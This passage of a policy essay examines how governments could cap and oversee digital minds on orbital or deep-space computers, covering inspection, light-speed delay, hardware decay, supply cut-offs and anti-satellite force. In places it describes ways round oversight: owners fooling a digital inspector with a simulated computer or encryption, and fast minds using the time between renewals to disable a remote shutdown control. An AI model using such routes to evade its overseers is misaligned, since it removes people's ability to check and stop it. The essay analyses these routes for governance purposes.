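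The government and the owner would first have to agree on what to count. Even with full access to a language model, an inspector could not tell whether each conversation or each persona was a mind, and so would need a legal definition.

Both sides would also have to trust the inspector. The owner might worry that a foreign government had hidden code in the inspector to steal secrets, while the government might worry that the owner had found a way to fool the inspector. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar difficulty with "treaty bots", AI systems that two distrustful parties would use to enforce an agreement. The parties could build one together, but a skilled party might slip in a flaw that the other couldn't detect. The less skilled party could instead design it and have the more skilled one check it, but this would fail if the less skilled party couldn't build a capable enough system.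 A small country that wanted to inspect an American or Chinese computer might have that problem.

### Can the inspector trust what it sees?

Even an honest inspector can be deceived by whoever controls the computer it runs on. An owner could run the inspector inside a simulated computer with 200 minds and a lot of apparently empty memory, while thousands of other minds ran elsewhere on the same hardware. The inspector would then honestly report far too few minds.

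Special chips could make this harder by using a built-in secret key to sign a statement of which software they are running, a technique called remote attestation. The government could trust the statement only if it knew that the owner had never extracted the key or replaced the chip. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken several such systems on the ground. Tampering would be much harder in orbit, so the government would mainly need to inspect and seal the chips before launch.

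A government could also test the memory directly. It would ask the owner to pause the minds and move them into storage. It would then send the satellite enough random data to fill all its fast memory. If the satellite could return any part of the data on demand, that memory would have no room for hidden minds. Computer scientists call this a proof of secure erasure. At 26 gigabits per second, the average speed of the link in Turyshev's example, filling 20 terabytes would take less than two hours. The owner could cheat by keeping some of the data on a neighbouring satellite, so the government would have to set very tight time limits for the replies. It would also need to know how much memory the satellite had, which again would require an inspection before launch.

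Encryption could also defeat the inspector. Bostrom and Shulman accept that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so an inspector without the key would see only what looked like random numbers. Current methods slow most programs by a factor of thousands or more. With a 10,000-fold slowdown, a satellite able to run 500 minds at human speed could run only one, at a twentieth of that speed. That would be a serious drawback for an owner who wanted many fast minds, but it might be acceptable to someone determined to keep one mind hidden, and better methods would reduce the slowdown. A cap could forbid any computation that the inspector couldn't read, although ordinary customers with confidential data might object.

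### When the owner refuses

An unwilling owner could refuse to run the inspector. If the state of registry had adopted the cap, it could treat refusal as a breach. Other states would have to bargain with that state or keep the owner's services out of their markets.

An owner could also let the digital inspector examine one satellite and leave another undeclared. The inspector would find nothing wrong with the first and have no access to the second. Radar and inspector satellites would be more useful here, because they might find the second satellite and show that it was large enough to matter. Other states could then demand access to it.

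The host might respond by guarding its computers. The Secure World Foundation reports growing interest in "bodyguard" satellites, which could shadow an inspector or get in its way. A government that still wanted to see the software could try to hack in, and the foundation's report discusses possible attacks through the open-source software that satellites use. But hackers might reach only part of the system or be shown a decoy, and they wouldn't have the owner's help in checking the hardware. The host would probably treat the intrusion as an attack.

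## What does light-speed delay do to authority over fast minds?

Light-speed delay could make fast minds wait what feels to them like weeks or decades for an answer from a government on Earth. Within the solar system, the delay would hardly help them outgrow a cap, because building computers takes far longer than sending a message. At another star, a population could multiply hundreds of times in the time it takes to send Earth a message and get a reply.

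### How long an answer takes

A message to a computer at distance d takes d/c to arrive, where c is now the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. The reply takes as long again. A mind with a speed-up of s therefore experiences a round trip of

T = s × 2d/c.

| Location of the computer | Distance from Earth | Human speed | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low orbit | 550 km | 0.004 seconds | 3.7 seconds | 1 hour |
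| The Moon | 384,000 km | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes | 30 days |
| Mars at its nearest | 55 million km | 6 minutes | 4.2 days | 12 years |
| Far side of Earth's orbit | 299 million km | 33 minutes | 23 days | 63 years |
| Mars at its farthest | 401 million km | 45 minutes | 31 days | 85 years |

These are minimum times. A satellite in low orbit is rarely directly above a ground station, so signals usually travel farther than its altitude. The Sun blocks the direct path to the far side of Earth's orbit, so messages there would need a relay and a slightly longer route.

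Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that his best guess for a typical em is a speed-up of 1,000. A speed-up of a million is much more speculative. With today's chips and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per mind, a gigawatt could run only about four minds that fast. Each could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day, according to a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024).

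### Henson's shrinking communities

Keith Henson (2012), a veteran campaigner for space settlement, argued in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* that fast minds would have little use for space. He reasoned that people find intelligence attractive, so uploads would compete to think faster until they reached their hardware's limit, perhaps a million times human speed. They would then want to live close together to avoid long pauses in conversation.

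Henson assumes people can tolerate a two-second round-trip delay in conversation. This lets them be up to 300,000 km apart at human speed, but at most 300 metres apart if they run a million times faster. He imagines a sphere 300 metres across, covered by a single layer of computers, each a 10 cm cube running one mind. Its surface of about 283,000 square metres would hold 28 million minds. At 20 kW each, they would use roughly 560 GW (Henson gives 540), so he puts the sphere in the deep ocean, where water could carry off the heat.

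The population limit falls sharply as minds speed up, because the sphere's area depends on the square of its width. A community could have 2.8 billion members at 100,000 times human speed, but only 280,000 at ten million times. Henson calls this a "physics-enforced oligarchy".

Henson's power figure assumes hardware about 12,000 times as efficient as today's chips, if each mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Even with that hardware, the same community in space would need almost 900 square kilometres of radiators, based on Forethought's figure for a panel at 20°C. If he is right, the fastest minds would stay in Earth's oceans, where governments could reach them more easily than in deep space.

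Minds running a million times faster than humans would wait about 63 years of their own time for a reply from the far side of the Earth's orbit, not the 2,169 years Henson gives. The round trip is about 600 million km, which light covers in 2,000 seconds, and a million times that is 63 years. His delays for the Moon (two months) and the opposite side of the Earth (three days) are about twice the correct values, perhaps because he doubled a distance that was already a round trip. *Upload/Download* (Resch, 2024) quotes a January 2024 message in which he reposted the essay with the figures unchanged.

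The correction weakens Henson's case against large societies in space. He thought two thousand years was a long time for a single state to wait for an answer. Sixty-three years is still a very long wait, but a person could ask a question when young and live to hear the reply. His figure of 20 million subjective years for a spacecraft ten light years away is correct.

### Hanson's fast cities

Hanson disputed Henson's assumptions in *Henson On Ems*. Ems don't reproduce through sex, so he doubted that sexual competition would determine how fast they run, and he thought they might be unable to afford a million-fold speed-up. He also argued that a culture can extend farther than people can talk without a pause. Humans had integrated cultures when messages took weeks, and they still have many separate cultures now that they can talk almost instantly.

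Hanson does expect fast minds to cluster, though less tightly. He predicts that most ems would live in a few large, dense cities. Ems running at 1,000 times human speed would need to be within 15 km of each other to meet naturally in virtual reality, according to his summary of *The Age of Em*. At that distance, a signal's round trip takes a tenth of a subjective second, about human reaction time. A reply from low orbit would take almost four subjective seconds, too slow for normal conversation but fast enough for written messages.

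Travel would cause much longer delays than signals. At 1,000 times human speed, a three-day flight to the Moon would last eight subjective years, and a two-year flight to an asteroid would last 2,000. The passengers could be paused on the way, but their hardware would still be out of use. In Hanson's forecast, the em economy doubles about once a month, so it would grow about 17 million-fold during a two-year flight. An investor would need an extraordinary return to send computers to an asteroid instead of using them in a city.

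This explains why most fast minds might stay near Earth, but a few owners could still leave. In the comments on *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, a LessWrong essay that makes a similar case to Henson's, several people object that one group with different preferences would be enough to start an expansion. Similarly, one owner could break a cap without persuading anyone else to follow.

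### Orders, appeals and changes to a cap

Suppose a government lowers the limit for a computer on the far side of Earth's orbit from 500 copies to 400. The minds there run at 1,000 times human speed, so the order reaches them about 12 subjective days after the government sends it. If they appeal, they must wait 23 subjective days for an answer even if the court decides instantly.

For fast minds anywhere in the inner solar system, human deliberation would usually cause far more delay than the speed of light. If judges took a week to decide a case, minds running 1,000 times faster than humans would experience a wait of about 19 years. If the legislature took a year to change the cap, they would experience a wait of 1,000 years. Minds in a data centre next door to the court would wait almost as long. Light-speed delay would become the main obstacle only if the government's own officials were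 digital minds that could decide within minutes.

The legal duty of "continuing supervision" would also be hard to carry out. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, notes that it is unclear what this duty requires on long missions, and that governments may be unable to monitor a settlement on Mars continuously. Fast minds would create a similar problem even in low orbit. If a regulator checked a satellite once a minute, minds running at 1,000 times human speed would experience about 17 hours between checks, and minds running at a million times human speed would experience about two years.

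How much harm the delay does depends on the purpose of the cap. If an owner on the far side of the Earth's orbit were torturing a mind that ran a million times faster than a human, the victim could suffer for 63 subjective years in the 33 minutes between sending a complaint and receiving help. If the cap was meant to protect elections or welfare budgets, the delay would make almost no difference, because elections and welfare payments follow the calendar on Earth.

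### Waiting compared with growing

Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, compares fast computing to holding an empire together. He argues that an empire fails if a rebellious province can build an army or fortify itself before troops arrive from the capital. If computers get faster while messages don't, "provinces" can rebel more quickly.

Fast minds could plan a rebellion quickly, but to increase their total computing power they would need more chips, solar panels and radiators, and factories don't speed up just because the designers think faster. Forethought reports multi-year backlogs for the gas turbines that could power new data centres on Earth. Orbital computers need rockets instead of turbines, and a factory in space would first have to be built.

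If a population doubles every D years, then during an exchange of messages lasting t years it grows by a factor of

G = 2^(t/D).

The speed-up does not appear in this formula. If a population of one million on the far side of Earth's orbit doubled every year, it would gain about 44 members during one exchange of messages. If it doubled every month, as Hanson expects the em economy to do, it would gain about 530.

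Fast thinking could still shorten D by improving factories. Hanson thinks the speed of ems would add little to growth, and he bases his estimate partly on how long factories take to produce their own mass in new equipment. According to the critique at Econlib, political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks will stop the world economy from ever doubling in a year, let alone a month. Even on Hanson's forecast, a regulator in the solar system could exchange more than a thousand messages with the far side of the Earth's orbit while the population there doubled.

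Light-speed delay weakens a cap on the number of copies more than a cap on hardware, because an owner could slow down the existing minds and start thousands more on the same hardware before a message could reach Earth and a reply come back.

The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light years away, so an exchange of messages would take about eight and a half years. A population of digital minds there that doubled every year would grow about 360-fold in that time, from one million to 360 million. If it doubled every month, it would use up the star's entire energy output before the first reply arrived. By the time a response from a regulator on Earth reached the population, it would have changed drastically.

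Writers who assume that minds run at human speed also see a sharp difference between governing across planets and governing across stars. *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man* (2012) favours a federation of worlds within the solar system but finds one between stars "far more doubtful" because of the delay. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) warns that settlers at another star could drift away from their home civilisation and eventually fight it, and suggests that it would be better for a civilisation to move all at once.

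*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that an "interstellar Napoleon" could not rule colonies farther away than light travels in a lifetime. For a human who lives 80 years, this rough limit is 80 light years. For a mind that lives 80 subjective years at 1,000 times human speed, it is about 29 light days, which is far beyond Neptune. At a million times human speed, it is about 760 million km, roughly the distance from the Sun to Jupiter. But a digital mind might live much longer than 80 subjective years, and a government can outlast all its members.

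### Slowing down and pausing

A fast mind could pause after sending a message to Earth, so it wouldn't experience the wait for a reply. One person in the LessWrong discussion says that if watching a bullet cross a room became boring, "I'd probably just go to sleep for a few milliseconds." Another contributor doubts that quick thinking makes anyone impatient, since how much a mind cares about the future may depend more on how long it expects to live.

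Pausing would be especially useful in appeals. If a local official thought that a computer was running 100 copies too many, the official could pause 100 of them and store their files until a court on Earth decided the case. If the copies won, they could resume without having experienced the delay, although friends who had kept running might be decades older.

A government could also limit how fast distant minds run. Sandberg points out that regulators can impose speed limits, such as the delays some stock markets use to restrain high-frequency traders. To keep a message's round trip to Earth under one subjective day, a government would have to limit minds on the far side of Earth's orbit to about 43 times human speed, and minds on the Moon to about 34,000 times. But the regulator would have to check the speed of every mind, which might be as hard as counting them.

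The main drawback of slowing down is falling behind competitors. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, consider how a civilisation could use relativity to slow its time, by travelling at almost the speed of light or orbiting close to a huge black hole. Long journeys would then seem short to everyone in it. But they warn that rivals could arise outside it within a relatively short time. A digital population could slow down by using less computing power, but it too would fall behind any population that kept running at full speed.

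### Officials on the spot

A government could avoid much of the delay by sending a digital official to live on the computer and enforce standing rules, contacting Earth only about cases the rules did not cover. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* expects distant settlements to work this way, with authority built into local systems because nobody can wait for instructions. It compares them with the Hanseatic League, a network of trading cities, and with chartered companies such as the East India companies, which exercised quasi-sovereign power across oceans.

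The essay concludes that "Distance, not ideology, ends empires." But its own examples, Rome ruling by road and Britain by sea, show that this can take a long time. The chartered companies suggest a different danger, that a local agent may become an independent power.

A digital official would have plenty of time to change its mind. Hanson expects ems to become too inflexible to compete after a few subjective centuries, which would take a few months at 1,000 times human speed and a few hours at a million times. The government could replace an ageing official with a fresh copy from a file stored on the computer. This would limit drift without another message from Earth, but every replacement would have the same weaknesses, so an owner who learned how to deceive one could deceive the others.

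Some rules could be enforced without an official. Stock exchanges already use automatic circuit-breakers to halt trading when prices move too far. Sandberg warns that such rules work only if they respond to the right signal; otherwise they cause false alarms or miss the real problem. A device that cut the power when a computer exceeded its licensed wattage would have a clear signal, but one that responded to the number of minds would need a reliable way to recognise a mind.

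Processors that needed a signed renewal every month would avoid the delay, because a regulator could shut down a computer on the far side of the Earth's orbit by withholding the renewal. The Space Review similarly suggests that future embargoes might work through expired access keys instead of naval patrols. But minds running at 1,000 times human speed would have 83 subjective years between renewals to look for a way round the control.

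### Cut off from Earth

Delay would also isolate distant minds from Earth's economy. A trader on the far side of Earth's orbit would see prices almost 17 minutes old. Henson describes trading firms on Earth moving to buildings closer to an internet hub to gain a few microseconds. A digital lawyer on the far side of the orbit could still draft a contract for a client on Earth, who would receive it at least 33 minutes after asking. But if the lawyer ran at 1,000 times human speed and had to ask the client a question, it would wait 23 subjective days for the answer, even if the client replied at once.

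The delay would interfere less with politics. Distant minds could not join a live debate on Earth, but they could read the speeches and send their ballots within the hour. They could outvote humans by sheer numbers only if governments on Earth chose to count those ballots.

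## How long could off-world computing last without supplies or contact from Earth?

A computer in space would probably lose half its processing power in about seven years if nobody repaired it, although a few of its chips might work for decades. Losing contact with Earth would soon ruin a company that sold computing to customers there, but it would do much less harm to a community of digital minds that wanted only to keep existing. Both would eventually need new chips from Earth, because nobody can yet make chips in space.

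### How quickly the processors fail

Forethought assumes that an orbital data centre would lose about 9% of its computing power each year to failed chips. The share left after t years would be

S = 0.91^t.

That leaves 62% after five years and half after about 7.3 years.

The 9% comes from a cluster of 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs) that Meta used to train a language model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributes 58.7% of them to GPU problems. At that rate, there would be about one GPU problem a year for every ten GPUs. But an interruption doesn't always mean a dead chip, and one faulty machine can cause several interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that in a later run on 32,000 GPUs, 37 interruptions from numerical errors came from seven servers. Permanent losses on the ground are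 therefore probably below 9%.

Losses in space could be higher. Forethought is inconsistent about whether its figure includes radiation damage, and it calls chip failure one of its larger unknowns. The table shows how much the results depend on the failure rate.

| Computing lost each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 54% | 23 years |
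| 9% | 62% | 39% | 15% | 7.3 years |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 3.1 years |

A computer's lifetime grows much more slowly than its size. If 9% of the remaining processors failed each year, a satellite with 72 would be down to its last one after about 45 years, and a gigawatt data centre with more than half a million would get there after about 140. These figures assume that old chips fail no faster than new ones, but Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, expects failure rates to be high just after launch, fall, and then rise again as parts wear out.

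### Power, radiation and fuel

Cheap silicon solar panels like Starlink's lose about 8% of their output a year in Forethought's model, which leaves 66% after five years. This wouldn't make the loss of computing much worse, because failed chips don't need power. An owner who wanted the satellite to last could buy space-grade panels, which lose only about 0.2% a year. Those cost $50 to $100 per watt, or $6 million to $12 million for 120 kW, while the silicon panels cost less than a dollar per watt.

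Radiation damages chips gradually. Google tested one of its AI processors with a proton beam and found no permanent failures at doses up to 15,000 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation), although the memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rad. A satellite at 550 km receives about 150 rad a year behind 10 mm of aluminium, so its memory would reach 2,000 rad after roughly 13 years. At 800 km the dose is 1,000 to 2,000 rad a year, and the memory might become unreliable within two years. Turyshev assumes thinner shielding and estimates a dose of about 5,000 rad in five years even at 600 km.

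A lower orbit has less radiation but more air. At 550 km, a satellite that can't use its thrusters usually falls back to Earth within about five years, and Starlink's thrusters are rated for only five years of use. At 1,000 km it might stay up for centuries. A computer in deep space would have no drag and would be outside Earth's radiation belts, though exposed to solar storms.

Moving parts may fail before the chips do. The wheels that keep a spacecraft pointing the right way are a common weak point, and those on the Hubble telescope lasted roughly 15 years. Coolant pumps matter even more, because a computing unit would have to shut down if its coolant stopped flowing, even if its chips still worked. Turyshev calculates that a 5 kW unit without coolant flow would warm by 0.4°C a second, using up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute.

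Some spacecraft have lasted far longer than any of these estimates. NASA launched Voyager 1 in 1977, and its computers were still working in 2025, though they are vastly slower than an AI processor. When one of its memory chips failed, engineers on Earth restored the spacecraft in 2024 by moving the affected software to other parts of its memory. Digital minds on an off-world computer might manage that kind of repair without help from Earth, since some of them could be engineers.

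### Repairs and stockpiles

Turyshev estimates what it would take to keep a one-megawatt cluster in orbit running indefinitely. Each year, robots would carry out about 70 repairs and more than 320 planned replacements, many of them upgrades to newer hardware. The cluster would need about 6.6 tonnes of supplies a year, roughly a tenth of its own mass. At that rate, a one-gigawatt cluster would need 44 Starship loads a year. A community willing to keep using old chips could skip the upgrades but would still need the repairs.

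Little servicing has been done in orbit so far. In 2007 a robotic arm on an American test satellite replaced a battery and a flight computer, and since 2020 two commercial spacecraft have docked with ageing communications satellites to take over their steering. Swapping hundreds of parts a year would be a much larger job, and the consultancy BCG lists maintenance in orbit among the main obstacles to space-based data centres. Turyshev's plan leaves stuck connectors and unexplained leaks to robots with special tools or, if they can't manage, to visiting astronauts, who would not be available to a computer cut off from Earth.

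It could carry spares, however. To keep a satellite at full power for 20 years while 9% of its processors fail each year, an owner would need almost two spares for every working processor, if a robot could install them. Without a robot, the owner would have to launch 6.6 times as many processors as the satellite needs for enough to survive to the end. The computing hardware for an AI1-sized satellite costs about $3 million, so two spare sets would add about $6 million, provided they didn't deteriorate in storage. Turyshev plans only enough spares to last six months between deliveries, but his design is for a business that expects to be resupplied.

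### Chips from Earth

Stockpiles run out, and very few factories could refill them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors. It prints circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind. Three companies make nearly all of the fast memory these processors need. Forethought thinks chip production may limit the growth of orbital computing more than launches do.

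A few governments acting together could therefore cut off the supply of advanced hardware to a population of digital minds, except perhaps from China, which is building its own chip industry. The population's computing power would stop growing almost at once, but chips already in space would keep working.

Factories in space would end the dependence on Earth, but they are a long way off. Varda, an American company, has made drug crystals in orbit and returned them to Earth. Astronauts on the International Space Station have printed plastic and metal parts. The British company Space Forge has tested a furnace in orbit for growing semiconductor crystals, which factories on Earth would turn into chips. All of these projects use raw materials from Earth, and nobody is known to have made a working processor in space.

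Studies of self-expanding space industry are much more ambitious. In 1980 a NASA summer study proposed landing a 100-tonne robotic factory on the Moon that could build a copy of itself in a year. It estimated that the factory could make 90 to 96% of what it needed. The rest, which the study called "vitamin parts", included microelectronics and would come from Earth. In 2013 Philip Metzger and colleagues argued that as little as 12 tonnes of equipment, landed over about 20 years, could start an industry that would eventually be millions of times larger than that of the United States. The first machines would be crude and controlled remotely from Earth. Each generation would build a better one, and the chips would come from Earth until near the end of this process.

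Both proposals assume autonomous robots that can mine, refine, build and repair with hardly any human help. They also leave chips, the hardest product to make, until last. The newest lithography machines weigh about 150 tonnes, a full Starship load, and a chip factory needs many other machines and extremely pure chemicals. A government could therefore let a space industry grow for years and still control the supply of chips that its digital minds run on. But chips are light, so a single smuggled shipment could provide a lot of computing power. The minds could also run more slowly on simpler chips that are easier to make.

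### Cutting the link

A government can close ground stations on its own territory, but an operator doesn't need many. In Turyshev's example, a satellite that lost three of its four ground stations would keep roughly half its average data rate, because the extra stations mostly help when clouds block the laser. To isolate the satellite, a government would have to close or block every station, including those in countries that didn't share its cap.

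Satellite services can be difficult to jam. When Russia jammed Starlink in Ukraine in 2022, SpaceX had fixed the problem with new code by the next day, according to a Pentagon official quoted in Fox Business' *SpaceX nabs 'eye-watering' wins against Russian hackers in Ukraine, Pentagon says*.

Iran had more success. On 8 January 2026 its government shut down the internet during mass protests, but activists had smuggled in about 50,000 Starlink terminals. The authorities jammed Starlink's frequencies and broadcast false GPS signals, which make terminals miscalculate their position. Disruption rose from about 30% of Starlink traffic to more than 80% in a day, according to a report cited by CircleID. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) describes less severe disruption, with losses of up to 80% in some areas some of the time and little or none elsewhere. One terminal lost 20% of its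 data throughout a 24-minute test, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iranian GPS spoofing targets Starlink terminals, new research shows* (2026).

SpaceX responded with a software update. Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks* reports that, according to a group of Starlink users, losses in Tehran then fell from about 35% to about 10%. Forethought notes that SpaceX did not fully restore the service.

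The jamming stayed local because Starlink's beams are narrow, so a jammer has to be close to the terminal, according to Pultarova and Kim (2026) in *Iran's Authorities Failed to Jam Starlink, a Lifeline for its People*. A Ukrainian expert told them that each jammer covers an area only about 10 km across. Iran had far more control over its cables. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026) document in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* that it shut down the ground internet again on 1 March and kept it off for 86 days.

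Iran was trying to block thousands of hidden Starlink dishes on its own soil, whereas an orbital data centre might use a few large ground stations at known locations. These would be easier to jam from nearby, but a foreign government could protect the ones on its territory, and radio jammers wouldn't affect laser links. Diplomacy may not help either. In 2025 Iran asked the ITU to ban the unauthorised Starlink transmissions, and the American delegation replied that this was a matter for Iran's border control.

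### Pressure on the operator

Pressure on SpaceX has worked faster than jamming. *You Can't Block Space Internet* (Uren, 2026) describes how the company let criminals use Starlink at online scam compounds until a US congressional committee announced an investigation. Within a week, SpaceX said it had disabled 2,500 terminals near suspected compounds. Cutting off customers' payments might have achieved less, since SpaceX can provide the service free, as it did in Iran (Bloomberg, *Musk Offers Free Starlink in Iran as Internet Blackout Persists*, 2026).

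Even a cooperative operator may not know who is using its network. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Iranian forces had used Starlink in operations against American troops, and that Musk was "enraged" to learn of it (Paoletto, 2026, *Iran Used Elon Musk's Starlink to Attack US Forces*). SpaceX denied that Iran had used the service (SatNews, 2026, *SpaceX Denies Starlink Use by Iran as Dispute Escalates Over Terminals*). If the Post is right, some traffic for unlicensed minds might still get through after a government ordered a network to stop carrying it.

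An isolated computer could also send its data through another company's satellites. Kepler Communications, for example, has raised $430 million for a fleet of laser relay satellites, according to SatNews. A government could put pressure on the relay company too, if the company had assets or customers within the government's reach.

### Businesses and communities

A business is vulnerable because it needs a steady income. A gigawatt of computing in orbit costs $35 billion over five years in Forethought's middle case, so its operator would have to earn about $580 million a month to break even. A court could freeze the operator's bank accounts, and governments could ban its services from large markets. The business would probably obey the cap long before its chips wore out.

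A community of minds that had already paid for its computer would have no such bills. It might sell some work to buy spare parts, which would make it vulnerable to the same pressure as a business, but it could stop trading and rely on its stockpile.

| Form of pressure | Business with customers on Earth | Community that wants only to exist |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and seizures | Strong | Weak, unless it keeps money or agents on Earth |
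| Bans on its services | Strong in a large market | None if it sells nothing |
| Closing or jamming ground links | Stops its income if no other route remains | Isolates it but leaves it running |
| Refusing chips and launches | Stops growth, then shrinks the fleet | Slow, and slower with a stockpile |
| Withholding renewals for its processors | Stops the computer | Stops the computer, unless the minds disable the control |

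Isolation would be more dangerous for a community in low orbit than for one in deep space. Starlink satellites each make 35 to 40 manoeuvres a year to avoid collisions, and they rely partly on tracking data from the ground. Without it, they would be more likely to hit something. But a government that cut the link could no longer send a digital inspector or hear a complaint from a mistreated mind.

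Earth might need decades to enforce a cap by refusing supplies. If a community had ten times the computing power the law allowed and lost 9% of it each year, it would reach the limit in about 24 years. If the cap limited the number of copies instead, the community might stay above it even longer by running every mind more slowly as the chips failed.

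## Could an orbital or deep-space data centre be stopped by force?

A government with anti-satellite weapons could probably destroy one large data centre in low orbit. It would struggle to shoot down a big fleet of small satellites faster than a rich owner could replace them, and it would need months or years to reach a computer in deep space. If the minds on board matter morally, destroying the computer could be a mass killing, so the government would have good reason to look for other ways to stop it.

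### Satellites that missiles have destroyed

China, the United States, India and Russia have each used a missile to destroy one of their own satellites. The missile carries a small guided vehicle into space, and the vehicle rams the satellite. The debris counts below cover only pieces large enough to track.

| Country | Date | Altitude | Trackable pieces | How long the debris lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
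| China | January 2007 | 865 km | About 3,500 | Much of it is still in orbit |
| United States | February 2008 | About 250 km | About 175 | Under two years |
| India | March 2019 | About 280 km | About 130 | About three years |
| Russia | November 2021 | About 480 km | Over 1,500 | Most fell within about two years |

Altitude explains most of the difference in how long the debris lasted. The American and Indian tests took place so low that air resistance soon brought the pieces down. China hit an old weather satellite much higher up, where the air is far thinner, and Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) predicts that the debris will stay in orbit for decades. An early analysis, CelesTrak's *Chinese ASAT Test*, now looks too pessimistic in predicting that 79% of it would still be there after a century. In April 2026 the Secure World Foundation counted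 2,773 pieces still in orbit from all the weapons tests these four countries have carried out. Even if all of them came from the Chinese satellite, more than a fifth of its debris would have disappeared in 19 years.

Most of the planned data centres would be within range of such missiles. The Secure World Foundation estimates that the one China used in 2007 can reach 1,000 to 1,500 km, and Starmind's highest approved orbit is 1,002 km. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*, satellites are easier to hit than enemy missiles because they follow predictable paths, but nearly all current interceptors fall short of geostationary orbit.

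No country has ever used one of these missiles against another country's satellite. According to the Secure World Foundation, armed forces in current wars have used only non-destructive methods against satellites, such as jamming.

### The moratorium and the UN talks

In April 2022 the United States promised to conduct no more destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and several other countries soon did the same. That December, the UN General Assembly passed an American-led resolution calling on all states to make the same promise. Of the four countries that have destroyed satellites, only the United States supported it. China and Russia were among the nine states that voted against it, and India was among the nine that abstained.

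The resolution isn't legally binding. Both it and the American promise cover only tests, so neither would stop a government from firing at an unlicensed computer.

Since 2025, a UN working group has discussed how to prevent an arms race in space. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two sessions a year in Geneva until 2028. The Federation of American Scientists describes a July session, apparently the one in 2026, as more constructive than earlier ones. But governments still disagreed about which weapons to regulate, how to verify compliance and where to start. Some wanted a binding ban on destructive tests, while others objected that this would not cover developing or using the weapons, or weapons based in space. At the July 2026 session, a research centre in Vienna offered draft wording on destructive activities, according to VCDNP's *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space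 Threats* (2026).

The United States and China have moved weapons into orbit. On 14 September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said that America has "space control weapons" there, the first time an official had said so publicly, as Smith reports in *Meink* (2026). In October China fired a weapon from a satellite called Shiyan-33. According to Altman (2026), in *New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor Test From America’s Top Commander*, the weapon was apparently meant to hit a missile launched from Earth, and it is unclear whether it did. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*, cite a Reuters report that the test left no dangerous debris.

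The Associated Press' *Pentagon says China recently tested a space weapon* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded by repeating that it opposes weapons in space, while President Trump told reporters that "we test weapons in space" too. A ban on destructive tests by ground-launched missiles would not cover these weapons.

### The cost of shooting down a fleet

Forethought estimates that an interceptor costs tens of millions of dollars and a replacement satellite a few million. The satellite estimate fits today's communications satellites better than computing satellites, since Forethought elsewhere values the chips in one computing satellite at about $9 million. Even so, a computing satellite would probably cost less than the interceptor.

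The comparison depends heavily on the data centre's size. The table assumes that an interceptor costs $30 million, that one is enough to destroy any target, and that orbital computing costs $35 billion per gigawatt, as in Forethought's middle case.

| Size of each satellite or station | Cost to replace one | Number in 1 GW | Cost of interceptors for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kW (one AI1) | $4.2 million | About 8,300 | $250 billion |
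| 1 MW | $35 million | 1,000 | $30 billion |
| 40 MW (one module of Starcloud's planned station) | $1.4 billion | 25 | $750 million |
| 1 GW (a single station) | $35 billion | 1 | $30 million |

On these assumptions, a satellite costs less to replace than to shoot down if it uses less than about 860 kW. Starcloud's plan to attach its modules to one central structure would make training AI models easier, but it would also expose billions of dollars' worth of hardware to an attack with a few missiles. A very large station might survive the first hit, but probably not several.

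An owner can replace destroyed satellites only if it can still launch. A fleet backed by China or America could keep growing during an attack. But if the owner were a private outlaw whom every launch company refused, a government could permanently destroy ten AI1-sized satellites with ten hits, at a cost of $300 million. It might think that worth spending to stop the torture of thousands of minds, whatever the satellites had cost.

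Debris would be a bigger obstacle than money. If each of 8,300 satellites broke into only 175 trackable pieces, as in the American test, the attack would create about 1.5 million pieces, compared with the roughly 40,000 objects tracked now. The debris would endanger the attacker's satellites as well as everyone else's, and at 1,000 km much of it could stay up for centuries. Forethought warns that a reckless government with few satellites of its own could threaten to fill an orbit with debris, which might destroy many data centres at once.

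### Capture, beams and nuclear explosions

A spacecraft can also remove a satellite without breaking it. In January 2022 China's Shijian-21 attached itself to a dead Chinese navigation satellite in geostationary orbit and towed it up to a graveyard orbit. China presented this as clearing up debris, but the same method might work on an orbiting computer that another country wanted to remove. The Space Review notes that a servicing spacecraft's guidance system could also steer the craft into a satellite.

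Towing works on one satellite at a time, and the one that was towed was dead. A working data centre could fire its thrusters to avoid capture. Even if it were towed to another orbit, the minds would keep running as long as sunlight reached its solar panels.

Energy weapons would leave less debris. Forethought cites an American intelligence assessment that China is developing high-powered microwaves, which could disable a satellite's electronics from nearby. France and Germany have shown interest in lasers for non-destructive use, according to the Secure World Foundation. "Non-destructive" here means that the spacecraft stays intact, but a pulse that ruined its memory would still destroy the minds stored there.

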